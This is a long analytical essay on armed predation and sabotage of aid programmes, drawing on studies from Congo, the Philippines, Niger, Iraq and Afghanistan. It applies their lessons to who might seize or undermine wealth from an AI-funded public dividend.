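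How much wealth people can seize also depends on its physical form. The best evidence comes from eastern Congo, where armed groups have competed for minerals since the 1990s. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) compares coltan, an ore used in electronics, with gold. A coltan miner produces around 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks weighing up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner produces between a tenth of a gram and ten grams, which is easy to hide.

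In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used coltan. Processing firms rushed to buy the ore, driving its price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe investment. Armed groups in Congo are unlikely to have caused either boom, because the country produced too little gold to affect the world price and the coltan spike began with speculation far from the mines.

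Sánchez de la Sierra's team reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from local people's memories. In 2000 the share of coltan municipalities that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold municipalities. This resembles the effect of oil prices in Colombia, but besides looting, many of the armed groups settled at the coltan mines, blocked the roads out, taxed each load and protected the miners from other bandits. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out.

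When the price of gold rose, armed groups couldn't tax the gold itself because it was easy to hide, so they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their earnings. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed market stalls and households, and set up offices to collect the money. One militia, the NDC-R, had 38,480 adults on its tax rolls by 2017 and ran its own village censuses.

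The comparison between the minerals is imperfect because the gold boom came later, when many former rebels had joined the Congolese army and were running rackets from inside it. Leaving the army out of the analysis weakens the gold result, so part of the difference may come from who collected the taxes. People may also misremember which year a militia arrived, although the researchers cross-checked their accounts.

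Villages taxed by an armed group were not always worse off than villages without one. Those under local militias or army units had more savings, weddings and new arrivals than villages with no resident armed group, though the groups may have picked promising villages. Villages under outside armed groups did not have these advantages. An armed group that expects to keep collecting taxes has a reason not to ruin the people it taxes. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, shows that after a military operation permanently ended regular taxation in some Congolese villages, the same armed groups came back to rob them violently. A government that stops militias from taxing its payments but can't protect the recipients afterwards could therefore make them less safe.

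### From food convoys to shares in a fund

Food convoys, like loads of coltan, are bulky and slow, and they travel on roads that armed groups can block. The trucks and radios may be worth more to a militia than the food. Cash is easier to move and hide, but a militia can spend it immediately, whereas it may have to sell food first. *Food Aid and Violent Conflict* (Koppenberg, Mishra and Hirsch, 2023), a review of the research, finds arguments on both sides. Participants in one cash programme that Jenny Aker studied said cash was safer than goods because it was easier to conceal.

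Paying people through their mobile phones removes the need for a convoy, but gunmen can still force a recipient to transfer the money, or demand a cut from the shopkeeper who exchanges phone credit for cash. If they know that every adult gets the same amount on the first of the month, they don't need to find out who has money. The Congolese militias had to take a census before they could collect a tax per head. A universal payment would give them a good idea of what each household could afford.

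Shares in a public wealth fund are the hardest to take from an individual, particularly if the law forbids selling them. A robber could steal the dividend once it was paid, but not the shares. But everyone's claim would depend on one register and one pool of assets, so whoever controls the fund could take everything at once. Moving from food to cash to shares therefore protects recipients from gunmen but leaves them more exposed to whoever runs the state. Zürcher concluded that armed groups can loot or tax every type of aid, and electronic money is not clearly an exception.

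### Did American wheat prolong civil wars?

Stories of stolen food show that predation happens, but not how much it adds to war on average. Nunn and Qian used the American wheat harvest to separate the effect of food aid from donors' habit of sending it to countries at war. When harvests were good, the US government bought surplus wheat from farmers at a set price and shipped much of it abroad the next year. A good harvest in Kansas has no obvious connection to a civil war in Africa except through food aid.

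Nunn and Qian followed 125 countries from 1971 to 2006 and compared regular recipients of American food aid with countries that rarely received any. After large American harvests, conflict became more common among the regular recipients. For an average recipient, they estimated that 10 percent more food aid raised the chance of civil conflict in a given year by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 17.6 percent. This is the study in Zürcher's tally that found longer civil wars but no new ones. The effect appeared mostly in small conflicts and in countries that had fought recently. Nunn and Qian did not measure theft in these countries, but inferred from cases like Somalia that it was the likely cause.

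In *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, Christian and Barrett (2022) challenged the method. American wheat production and civil conflict both rise and fall over many years, so the 36 years of data may contain only one or two long waves rather than 36 independent observations, and two unrelated waves can easily coincide. Comparing regular with occasional recipients doesn't solve the problem if the regular recipients are also the countries most exposed to worldwide waves of conflict.

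The coincidence can even produce a convincing but false estimate. Suppose food aid has no effect on war, harvests have no effect on food aid, and donors send ten extra shiploads to any country at war. By chance, the years after big harvests fall in a violent era, when an extra 5 percent of countries are at war. Average aid per country then rises by half a shipload, because donors are responding to the wars. The method divides the rise in conflict by the rise in aid:

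$$\frac{0.05}{0.5} = 0.1$$

A researcher would conclude that each shipload raises the risk of war by 10 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. The calculation inverts the donors' response to war, so aid sent because of war appears to cause it. In an earlier version of the work, *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, Christian and Barrett ran simulations in which the method produced a misleading link even when the true effect was zero or ran in the opposite direction.

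This means that Nunn and Qian's data can't show whether food aid is harmful, and that one of the five cases of food and humanitarian aid in Zürcher's tally is much weaker than it looked. Nunn and Qian's finding that food aid starts few new wars relies on the same method, so it is also in doubt. A later study by Mary and Mishra used a different method and found that emergency food aid slightly reduced conflict. Koppenberg and colleagues, who include Mishra, don't trust that result either, because it becomes statistically insignificant without several questionable control variables. There is good evidence that armed groups have stolen and taxed food aid in many wars, but no reliable estimate of how this affects war on average.

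### Rebel attacks where relief arrives

In *Doing Harm by Doing Good?*, Wood and Sullivan (2015) compared areas within countries rather than whole countries. They divided 22 African states into squares about 55 kilometres across and mapped humanitarian aid and attacks on civilians during years of active conflict between 1989 and 2008. They then matched squares that received aid with similar squares in the same country and year that did not.

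They report that aid nearly doubled the rate of rebel attacks on civilians, relative to squares without aid. Their estimates imply that attacks fell in both groups over the period, by about half in the squares without aid but by only about 13 percent in the squares with it.

Aid may have kept the violence going by giving rebels something to steal. In 2002, for example, the Lord's Resistance Army attacked the Achol-Pii settlement in Uganda, home to 24,000 people, killing and abducting residents and looting food. But aid agencies try to anticipate where people will need help. If they sent more aid where they expected the fighting to continue, the same gap would appear even if the aid had no effect. Matching on past violence can't fully remove this problem. The data on attacks also come from news reports, and aid workers may bring more attacks to journalists' attention.

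Wood and Sullivan found no comparable effect on government violence. They suggest that governments may hold back where foreign aid workers are watching. As a second explanation for the rebel attacks, they propose that relief threatens rebels' authority over local people. Their data can't separate this from looting, although rebels who want loot need the deliveries to continue, while rebels defending their authority may want them to stop. Some exploratory results suggest that peacekeepers reduce the harm, which would fit either explanation.

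### What could be seized in an AI economy

Nobody has studied predation on AI wealth, so what follows is inference from food aid, minerals and the contest model.

| Asset | Who could take it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Governments; armed groups, in part | Nationalisation; extortion |
| Chips | Thieves, smugglers, corrupt officials | Theft in transit and resale |
| Company shares | Governments with authority over the company or its owners | Confiscation, freezing, special taxes |
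| Public wealth fund | Ruling parties, coup leaders | Replacing managers, changing who gets paid |
| Payment system | Officials, hackers | False recipients, redirected payments |

A data centre is more like a coltan mine than a gold mine. It is large, can't be moved, and has visible power lines running into it, so a government can find it and tax it. An armed group could also demand money for leaving the power lines alone. Chips are more like gold because they are valuable and small enough to smuggle, though they lose value as better ones appear.

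Shares are records of ownership, so taking them usually requires a court or a government. If a country's citizens own stakes in foreign AI companies, the greatest threat to those stakes might be another state. A foreign government could freeze the shares or tax away the profits, and the country's own police could not stop it.

In a rich country, the fund and the payment system seem the most tempting targets. Politicians, officials and perhaps army officers would be best placed to capture them, and might do so gradually and without violence. Food aid offers a precedent, since Zimbabweans in 2003 had to show a ruling-party membership card to receive government food. An official with access to a national payment system could exclude opponents much more easily. Hirshleifer's contests include election campaigns and lawsuits as well as battles, so even a nonviolent struggle over the fund could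 waste a great deal of money.

How much a party gains by winning control of the fund depends on how much it can then change. If the law guarantees everyone an equal payment and is hard to amend, the party gets little beyond a few well-paid jobs. If ministers choose the recipients or set the amounts, parties have the whole fund to fight over. An equal payment to everyone may therefore do more for peace by limiting what politicians can fight over than by changing how recipients feel.

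Growth makes the problem larger. Suppose AI increases the wealth in the earlier example from 100 to 500, and the government still secures 80 percent of it for citizens. Rivals now compete for 100 instead of 20, and the waste rises from 10 to 50. That is still a tenth of all the wealth, but it pays for five times as many lawyers or soldiers. To keep the contested part at 20, the government would have to secure 96 percent of the wealth.

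## When armed groups attack a programme because it works

Some armed groups want to stop a programme rather than live off it, because they expect it to win people over to the government or make recruits harder to find. The better the programme works, the more reason they have to sabotage it, and making the money harder to steal doesn't weaken that motive.

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000) uses the term "spoiler" more narrowly, for leaders and parties who use violence against an emerging peace because it threatens their power, world view or interests. For example, the Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of a UN-monitored election in 1992 and returned to war, and about 300,000 people died. By this definition, a guerrilla who burns down a school during a war with no peace process is not a spoiler, but the motive is similar if the guerrilla expects to be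 worse off once the school opens.

### Telling sabotage from theft

Armed groups rarely give an honest account of their motives, so researchers have to infer them from the pattern of attacks.

| Evidence | If the group wants the money | If the group wants the programme to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the money or goods arrive | Before the programme starts, while it can still be stopped |
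| Targets | Convoys, cash, shopkeepers, recipients on payday | Staff, public meetings, half-finished buildings |
| Attackers | Criminal gangs as well as rebels | Groups with a political stake in the outcome |
| Losses | Attackers take whatever they can use | Attackers destroy things and leave them behind |

These signs can mislead. A group that attacks before the money arrives may look like it is sabotaging the programme when it is trying to extort a promise of a share from officials. Fighters who burn down a clinic may steal the medicine first, so one attack can involve both sabotage and theft. Violence that stops when a programme ends fits either motive, because nothing is left to steal or sabotage.

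### Why rebels strike early

A government could try paying the rebels to leave a project alone. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost and Johnston, 2010) uses a bargaining model to explain why this can fail. In the model, a town is due to receive a development project. In each round of bargaining, the local rebels demand money or a political concession, and they attack if the town refuses, which hurts both sides. The town gives in whenever an attack would hurt it more than meeting the demand, so the amount the rebels can extract depends on how much damage they can do.

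A successful project reduces that damage. Villagers may start telling the army where the rebels are hiding, or young men may find better work than fighting. Let $C_0$ be what the rebels can extract in later years if the project fails, and $C_1$ the smaller amount they can extract if it succeeds. The project succeeds with probability $p_p$ if the rebels leave it in peace and $p_c$ if they attack. If an attack costs them $d$, they will hold off only in return for an immediate payment of at least

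$$(p_p - p_c)(C_0 - C_1) - d$$

Suppose the rebels can extract 100 from the town if the project fails and 40 if it succeeds. The project has a 90 percent chance of success if they leave it alone and a 40 percent chance if they attack. Attacking raises the amount they can expect to extract by $0.5 \times 60 = 30$ and costs them 5, so they want at least 25 to stay quiet. The town should be willing to pay anything below 40, because an attack would do 10 worth of damage and, on average, add 30 to what it must pay the rebels later.

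If the mayor can raise only 15, however, the rebels attack. The mayor could promise to pay them the other 10 later, on top of whatever they can still extort, but they have no reason to believe that promise. Once the project has succeeded, they can do only 40 worth of damage, so the town has no reason to pay more than that. Both sides would prefer the deal, but this commitment problem prevents it.

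Crost and Johnston's model does not limit what the mayor can pay, so I have in effect added that limit. Their condition for peace also contains a sign error.

With the sign corrected, a large enough payment up front always prevents the attack, so the argument works only if the payment is capped. A cap is realistic, because a poor municipality could hardly give guerrillas several years' worth of extortion money at once.

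Protecting the project also prevents the attack. If soldiers guard it well enough that it succeeds 80 percent of the time when attacked, attacking is worth only 6 to the rebels and costs them 5, so a payment of 1 is enough to deter them. Crost told the University of Illinois News Bureau that coordinating with security forces might help, but that aid agencies sometimes need to avoid looking like part of a counterinsurgency campaign.

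The rebels also have no reason to attack a project that doesn't threaten them. If a project's success would reduce the amount they could extract by only 10, from 100 to 90, they would gain 5 from an attack and lose 5. An attack can therefore be a sign that the rebels expect a project to work.

If this model is right, violence should begin before the money arrives and end once the project has clearly succeeded or failed. It could also occur in towns where the project never goes ahead. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, by contrast, a project changes the level of violence only while it affects the local economy.

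### Village grants in the Philippines

Rebels had plenty of warning about KALAHI-CIDSS, the Philippine village-grant programme. For six months before it started in a municipality, staff explained it to residents and asked officials to sign an agreement. Villagers then met to propose projects such as roads, water systems and school buildings, and elected representatives to decide with other villages which ones to fund. The average municipality received about $150,000, or 15 percent of its annual budget, in each of three or four rounds.

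Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province qualified. An independent firm ranked the municipalities, which made it harder for the ministry running the programme to favour particular places. In a later version of *Aid Under Fire*, Crost, Felter and Johnston (2012) used the Philippine army's incident reports to compare 399 municipalities within six places of the cut-off. In the year before preparations began, municipalities just above and just below the cut-off had suffered almost the same number of casualties.

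Over the programme's three years, eligible municipalities suffered 0.07 to 0.11 more casualties a month than they otherwise would have, or roughly one extra casualty each per year. The average across all 399 municipalities was 0.078 a month, so the increase was about as large as the usual level of violence. Crost and colleagues calculate that the programme would have caused 470 to 720 casualties if the effect were the same in all 184 participating municipalities. That total is doubtful because the poorest eligible municipalities, which were furthest from the cut-off, had fewer casualties than those near it.

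The increase was largest during the six months of preparation, at 0.25 to 0.39 extra casualties a month. Over the next 30 months it was several times smaller and mostly too small to distinguish from chance. These estimates imply that about half to two-thirds of the extra casualties came before the municipalities received any money. The attacks sometimes worked, and Crost and Johnston report that the ministry abandoned the programme in four municipalities because it feared for its staff.

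Rebels started most of the additional fighting, and government forces suffered most of the casualties. This finding is less certain than the overall increase, since the 2010 version of the paper divided the extra violence about evenly between the two sides. The army also recorded clashes with "lawless elements", criminal bands without clear political aims. Casualties in those clashes did not rise, although criminals should have been at least as interested in the money as rebels. Perhaps the gangs were too weak to attack, or soldiers were quicker to blame rebels when someone attacked a government programme.

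The communist rebels also opposed the programme openly. CISAC's *Felter: Insurgents attack aid programs to undermine governments*, a Stanford University article about the research, quotes them calling it "counterrevolutionary and anti-development". A group that only wanted a share of the grants would have had less reason to campaign against them.

In 2012 Crost and colleagues thought the results could reflect either sabotage or extortion. In the published version, Crost, Johnston and Felter (2014) favour sabotage. Sabotage seems the better explanation, but the case against extortion is incomplete. It would help to know whether the rebels left a town alone once its officials had paid them.

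### Does the rebels' cause matter?

Two rebel movements were active in the programme's area. The New People's Army (NPA) wanted a communist government for the whole country, while the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) wanted an independent Muslim state in the south. In *Conflict, Ideology and Foreign Aid*, Arcand, Bah and Labonne (2010) argue that the same aid should affect the two movements differently.

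The communists competed with the government for the same people's loyalty, so a popular road or clinic threatened them directly. The separatists recruited from a religious community whose identity a new road would not change. In Arcand and colleagues' model, each side can avoid a fight by fielding a force so strong that the other gives up the area. Aid makes the rebels less likely to win, so the government needs fewer troops to deter them and the rebels need more fighters to drive the government out. Arcand and colleagues expect the government to move first against separatists, so aid makes it easier to deter them peacefully. They expect communists to move first against the government, so aid makes a peaceful takeover harder and fighting more likely.

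Their results match the theory. Using local newspaper reports from 2003 and 2006, they estimate that the programme reduced events involving the MILF by 35 percent and increased events involving the NPA by 41 percent.

The communists' hostility to the programme is well supported, but the idea that it calmed the separatist MILF is not. In their 2012 paper, Crost and colleagues used the army's records and found more casualties in clashes with both groups, although the MILF result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Their data are also better suited to the question than those of Arcand and colleagues, who counted every event within 100 kilometres of a municipality. That area contained more than 35 other municipalities on average, so Arcand and colleagues could easily have credited the programme with changes that happened elsewhere. MILF violence was also falling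 sharply across the country between 2003 and 2006, which makes it hard to isolate any fall caused by the grants.

### Cash transfers in the same country

The ministry behind the village grants also ran Pantawid Pamilya, a conditional cash transfer that paid poor families about $200 to $370 a year. In a World Bank trial of the programme, 65 villages began receiving payments in 2009 and another 65 had to wait until 2011. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2016), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, found substantially fewer conflict incidents in the villages already receiving payments during the first nine months.

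In Crost and colleagues' 2014 working paper, the paid villages had 0.10 to 0.12 fewer incidents per village per year over two years. The effect appears to be about half as large in the second year as in the first, but this difference could be due to chance. The army also judged that rebels had less influence in the paid villages. This matters because a village can be quiet when rebels control it so firmly that nobody challenges them.

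The contrast with the village grants is more striking because the cash programme was much larger. About 165 households in each village would have received payments, totalling roughly $33,000 to $61,000 per village per year. The village grants came to about $6,000 per village in each round. If rebels had simply gone where the money was, the cash programme should have attracted more violence.

| | Village grants | Cash transfers |
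|---|---|---|
| Who received the money | Villages, for shared projects | Poor households with children |
| What rebels could attack | Meetings, staff, construction sites | Little, since most payments went to bank accounts |
| Comparison | 399 municipalities around a poverty cut-off | 130 villages chosen by lot |
| Estimated change | 0.85 to 1.3 more casualties per municipality per year | 0.10 to 0.12 fewer incidents per village per year |

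Crost and colleagues think the main difference was visibility. Rebels can threaten a public meeting or burn down a half-built school, but to stop a bank transfer they would have to find and intimidate scattered households. According to a World Bank blog post on an early version of the village-grant study, the researchers predicted this before they had results from the cash trial, so the idea deserves more weight than an explanation devised afterwards. But the cash programme was also partly visible, because officials checked the lists of recipients at community assemblies.

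Lead time may also have mattered. The village grants were publicised for half a year before any money arrived, and attackers could hope to get the whole municipality dropped from the programme. Crost and colleagues suggest that American army projects in Iraq had better results partly because they were small and insurgents had little time to plan against them. There is no such information about how much warning rebels had of the cash transfers, so the effects of visibility and lead time are hard to separate.

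The cash also gave families something to lose. An official told Crost and colleagues about wives in Basilan, a violent southern province, who pressed their husbands to hand in their guns because they feared the family might otherwise lose its payments. This is only one anecdote, and Basilan was not part of the trial, but payments that families can lose in this way should discourage fighting. The village grants had no such effect, because a rebel's family could use a new road like anyone else.

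All these explanations assume that the fall in violence was real, but the trial was small. A reduction of 0.10 to 0.12 incidents per village per year, across 65 villages over two years, comes to between 13 and 16 incidents. One guerrilla unit might operate in many neighbouring villages, so a decision by a few commanders could account for much of the reduction. The trial covered only eight municipalities, and the margin of error was calculated as if each village were independent, so it may be too narrow.

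Rebels may also have moved from paid villages to unpaid ones nearby. Each attack moved this way would widen the gap in attacks between paid and unpaid villages by two without changing the total. Crost and colleagues found no sign of this in the 2014 paper, but in the 2016 version they call the evidence inconclusive and say that displacement could explain the result. The trial is therefore good evidence that cash transfers need not provoke attacks as village grants did, but weaker evidence that cash transfers reduce violence overall.

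### Cash payments in Niger

A much larger experiment, in Niger, had a less encouraging result. The government paid poor households about $16 a month for two years, without conditions, and chose the villages by public lottery. *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner, 2024) used the lotteries to study the effect on violence in nearly 4,000 villages over seven years. The payments raised the chance of a severe conflict event in a given year by 0.63 percentage points while they lasted.

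Such events were rare. In an average year, only 0.46 percent of villages were the nearest village to one, according to Premand and Rohner's 2023 working paper. The payments roughly doubled this small risk. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, so the true increase could be slight or almost twice the estimate. The central estimate implies about 15 additional cases over the whole programme.

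The result also depends on the source of the conflict data. Premand and Rohner mainly used GDELT, a large database drawn from news and charity reports. When they repeated the analysis with ACLED, which records fewer events, the estimated increase was only 0.07 percentage points and statistically insignificant. ACLED may have missed small incidents, or a prominent government programme may have drawn more reporters to the villages it paid, which would make violence appear to rise in GDELT.

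If the increase was real, foreign groups such as the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram caused much of it. Terrorist events involving foreign actors rose by 0.34 percentage points, while those involving domestic actors barely changed. The effect appeared only from 2015, when jihadists became much more active in Niger. Premand and Rohner suspect sabotage, because these groups also attacked schools and health centres. The prime minister's office managed the programme, so its success would have reflected well on the state.

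The researchers had no reports of attackers seizing the payments, but they could not rule out looting because such thefts would be hard to detect in their data. The timing also fits poorly with sabotage. Unlike in the Philippines, violence did not clearly increase before the payments began. It rose in the second year, when households had already received a good deal of cash, and subsided after the programme ended. Looters might well produce this pattern, as might jihadists who attacked whatever the government was doing at the time.

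Premand and Rohner point out that Niger's payments could do little to discourage fighters who came from another country. A Nigerian member of Boko Haram loses nothing when a family in Niger stops receiving cash. The Philippine rebels relied on local recruits, whose families might have been receiving payments. Niger's programme also handed out banknotes, while most Philippine recipients were paid through a bank. Any of these differences could explain why violence fell in one trial and rose in the other, but two trials are too few to tell which did.

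Even if the increase was real, it would be a reason to send more protection along with the money, but not a good reason to stop the payments. The payments raised household consumption by about 10 percent, and Premand and Rohner calculate that the harm from a severe event would have to be 59 to 166 times as great as the benefit of the payments to cancel it out.

### Who would want an AI dividend to fail?

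An AI dividend in a peaceful country would have very different opponents from these rebels, and there is no direct evidence of how those opponents would behave.

An opposition party might have the most to lose. If voters gave the government credit for the dividend, the opposition could be out of power for years. A popular clinic posed a similar problem for the NPA. The owners of AI companies would dislike the taxes from the start, and a successful dividend would make them much harder to repeal. A movement that wanted to ban AI might lose supporters if monthly payments led them to accept the technology. A hostile foreign government might welcome the turmoil if the payments failed.

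Some of these opponents would be easier to satisfy than others. Stedman distinguishes limited spoilers, who want something specific that a settlement could give them, from total spoilers, who will accept only complete power. Most shareholders would be closer to limited spoilers, and a lower tax rate or some compensation might win them over. Payment is unlikely to satisfy people who want to abolish AI. The opposition party might accept the dividend if an independent body ran it, because the government would then get less credit.

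Most opponents would also have easier and safer options than violence. They could sue, lobby, fund a campaign against the dividend, or win the next election and repeal it. Stedman observes that spoilers who have signed an agreement tend to undermine it by stealth, while those outside it more often use open violence. A company that had publicly agreed to fund the dividend might quietly move its profits abroad. In a state at peace, this kind of sabotage seems much more likely than an armed attack.

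Violence is more plausible from people who have no hope of winning through courts or elections. They could attack both AI and the payments it funds by destroying a data centre. Foreign governments could try to disable the payment system remotely and, like the jihadists in Niger, would lose nothing themselves if the payments stopped.

The most dangerous period might be between the announcement of the dividend and the first payment, when opponents could still hope to stop it and nobody would yet rely on the money. A government could shorten this period by paying people through bank accounts they already have. But if it also rushed the public debate, it would give opponents a fair complaint about how the dividend was adopted, including some who might otherwise have accepted it.

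## Whether recipients become loyal to the government that pays

Rebels attack popular programmes because they expect the programmes to win people over to the government. Winning people over could mean any of three things. Recipients may feel grateful. They may decide that the government is more competent or more committed to their area than they had thought, whether or not the money improved their lives. Or they may start telling soldiers where the rebels are hiding, which they can do without liking the government if they think life would be worse under the rebels.

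Gratitude, loyalty and cooperation can each occur without the others. A grateful villager may be too afraid to give the army information, and an informer may despise the army but want the clinic to stay open. Most studies of aid in war measure only violence, so they can't show which of the three changed.

### Why villagers inform

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, model a war in which the army could easily beat the rebels if it knew who they were, and some villagers know. The government decides how much to spend on patrols and on services worth $g$ to the village, while the rebels decide how much violence $v$ to attempt. The villagers see both sides' choices and then choose whether to inform on the rebels.

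If the government gains control of the area, the villagers enjoy the services but have to live under a government they may dislike, which costs them $n$. If the rebels keep control, the villagers lose the services and suffer from the violence. They therefore inform when

$$g - n > -v, \quad \text{or} \quad n < g + v$$

Neither the army nor the rebels know $n$. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With services worth 20 and violence of 30, the villagers inform if $n$ is below 50, so the chance of a tip is 50 percent. Doubling the services to 40 raises the chance to 70 percent.

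The rebels take this into account. More violence does more damage but also gives the villagers more reason to inform. If a tip lets the army take control 80 percent of the time, and attacks cost the rebels nothing to mount, the damage they can expect to do is

$$v\left(1 - 0.8 \times \frac{g+v}{100}\right)$$

This is greatest at $v = 52.5$ when services are worth 20, and at $v = 42.5$ when they are worth 40. Better services reduce violence even though nobody has become richer, found a job or changed their mind about the government. But if the army never patrols, it can't act on a tip, and the services have no effect on the rebels.

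The result also requires the villagers to lose the services if the rebels win. If they kept the clinic either way, $g$ would appear on both sides of the inequality and cancel out, as the unconditional payment cancelled out of the labourer's decision to fight. American practice in Afghanistan was close to the model. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials there who could approve aid projects, 61 percent said they would halt a project if local people gave more support to the insurgents. Villagers who cooperate on these terms are keeping a bargain and may not be loyal to the government.

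### Small projects in Iraq

In Iraq, the Commander's Emergency Response Program let American officers fund local projects. The program and two similar funds spent about $3.1 billion on nearly 30,000 projects. Berman, Shapiro and Felter compared the spending with attacks on American-led and Iraqi forces in 104 districts from 2004 to 2008.

Districts that received more money had more attacks, because commanders spent it where they expected trouble. Berman and colleagues therefore tested whether attacks in a district fell when spending there rose from one half-year to the next. They found no clear effect from 2004 to 2006. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar per resident prevented about 1.6 attacks per 100,000 people over half a year. Over the five years studied, districts averaged about 59 attacks per 100,000 people and $10.56 of spending per resident each half-year. At the 2007–2008 rate,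 that much spending would have prevented around 17 attacks per 100,000 people.

The United States sent more troops in early 2007 and changed how it used them. In Baghdad, soldiers moved from large bases outside the city to more than 60 small outposts inside it. Across Iraq, they patrolled more on foot and spent more time with local leaders, which should have taught them what residents wanted. Berman and colleagues credit these tactics more than the extra troops, because the result held when they left out the districts that received reinforcements. But other changes in Iraq could also explain the result. Some leaders in Anbar, a largely Sunni province, had begun sharing information in 2006, before the new tactics spread nationwide. Berman and colleagues allowed for separate trends in Sunni areas, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

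Projects costing up to $50,000 reduced violence almost six times as much per dollar as the programme as a whole. Officers could approve the small projects quickly, whereas larger ones needed permission from distant superiors and a signed agreement with a local official. Small projects are also easier to cancel if residents shelter insurgents. The United States spent much more on other reconstruction, but that spending did not reduce violence.

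In *Modest, Secure, and Informed* (2013), Berman, Felter and colleagues extended the data to 2009 and examined what made projects work. In districts without a combat battalion, an extra dollar per resident spent on small projects was associated with about 1.5 fewer attacks per 100,000 people, a difference that could be due to chance. With four battalions present, their estimates imply about six fewer. Teams of development experts also seem to have helped. The same increase in spending was associated with about ten fewer attacks where a team was present and between three and four fewer where there was none.

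These comparisons fit the information model, but none of the data records whether anyone informed on insurgents. One civilian programme trained local groups to choose and build small projects, which should have made the projects popular, yet it had no clear effect on violence. A second civilian programme, which created jobs as well as small public works, did appear to reduce violence, but wages could explain that even if nobody informed. The wage explanation fits poorly with the 2011 paper's finding that Iraqi districts with higher unemployment had fewer attacks. We would expect more attacks in those districts if the insurgents' main problem was finding recruits.

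Small projects had an advantage in Afghanistan as they did in Iraq, but the overall fall in violence did not carry over. Chou (2012), in *Violence and development assistance in Afghanistan*, found no significant reduction in violence from the military programme or from two civilian ones, although small military projects that depended on people sharing information did somewhat better. Adams (2015), in *Military-led development in Afghanistan*, found, across 398 districts, less violence with small military projects and more with large ones. Projects that officers could pay for with cash on hand also worked better than those that needed administrative approval.

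### Village grants in Afghanistan

A lottery decided which villages joined Afghanistan's National Solidarity Program first, whereas commanders had chosen where to spend their money. The $2 billion programme gave villages up to $60,000 each for roads, irrigation, electricity or sanitation, and required them to elect councils of men and women to help decide how to spend the money. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov studied 500 villages in ten districts from 2007 to 2011. The lottery had assigned half of these villages to the programme. They surveyed nearly 14,000 villagers and used American military reports to count attacks within 15 kilometres of each village.

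Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2025) report in *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* that a development programme in Afghanistan improved economic conditions, raised support for the government and reduced violence in the interior of the country, but increased violence in villages near the Pakistani border. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Development programs in war zones* (2025), the improvements occurred in eight districts and lasted four years, while violence increased in the other two.

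In the interior, most of the insurgents were local men who relied on their neighbours for food, shelter and intelligence, so they suffered when those neighbours preferred the government. Near the border, more of them came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan, so they had less to lose if attacking a project angered villagers. The information model predicts something similar, since tips are less useful to an army when the insurgents are in another country. In Niger, too, most of the extra violence came from foreign groups.

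But this explanation depends on just two border districts, which probably differed from the interior in many ways. The trial had also produced an earlier explanation. In a 2012 version of *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov reported that the programme had no effect in areas that were already very violent, which supported Zürcher's view that aid works best in fairly secure places. When they later compared explanations for the difference between regions, they rejected initial violence, along with ethnicity and opium production. Researchers who have seen the results from ten districts can usually find some factor that separates the successes from the failures, so the border explanation needs a test elsewhere.

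The finding about the interior is stronger because grants were assigned at random and the study measured both attitudes and violence. Counting attacks within 15 kilometres may understate the effect, because one ambush could be counted for both a village with a grant and a neighbouring village without one. It is unclear whether violence fell because villagers liked the government more, because they were also better off and may have had less reason to fight.

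In *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency*, Sexton used partly random variation in how the United States administered some of its aid and found that civilian aid reduced insurgent violence only in Afghan districts that pro-government forces already controlled. In contested districts it significantly increased violence, which he attributes to insurgents resisting projects that would weaken them. This is consistent with Beath and colleagues' results, because a district can have many attacks while remaining under government control. Insurgents may also respond differently to a foreign army's project than to one run by a village council.

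### Cash and training in Kandahar

Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, argue that research on winning "hearts and minds" seldom measures people's attitudes. They asked aid recipients about theirs directly, in and around Kandahar, a southern Afghan city where the Taliban were recruiting. The charity Mercy Corps offered vocational training to young people there, many of whom had fled fighting. The researchers randomly assigned 2,597 applicants to three or six months of training or to a waiting list. They then held a second lottery among the 1,168 people whose phone accounts they could match to their records, and gave the winners $75, about four months' wages for an unskilled labourer.

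Someone in Kandahar might not safely admit to supporting the Taliban, so the researchers used a spinner that the interviewer couldn't see. One time in six it told the person to say yes, one time in six to say no, and otherwise to answer truthfully. Nobody could tell what a particular yes meant, but the researchers could work out the average. If 40 percent of a group said yes, for example, the true share would be

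$$\frac{0.40 - 1/6}{2/3} = 0.35$$

In a separate test, the researchers told some respondents that the government supported a policy and others that the Taliban did, then compared how much the two sets of respondents liked the policy.

Training slightly improved people's chances of earning money but did not change which side they supported. Two weeks after the cash payment, support for the Taliban relative to the government, as measured by the policy test, was about 13 percentage points lower among people assigned cash. Eight months later this shift had disappeared. Among those who had received cash without training, willingness to help the Taliban over the government was 10.8 points higher than among similar people who had received neither, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 points.

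After eight months, the effect of cash on willingness to help was 16.7 points more favourable to the government among people who had also been offered training than among those who had not. Lyall and colleagues conclude that the combination won lasting support. But their estimates imply that cash moved people offered training only about 6 points towards the government, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Much of the difference arose because cash turned people who had not been offered training against the government.

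No group that received cash had a higher income at either survey, so gratitude for a better income can't explain this. Almost half the recipients had spent most of the money on housing, and few had started a business. Lyall and colleagues suggest that people were judging the government's competence and commitment, and that a longer programme with several parts gave them more evidence. They admit they had not set out this argument before seeing the data. The government's gain from the cash is also odd, because the text messages announcing it named a "foreign donor" as the source.

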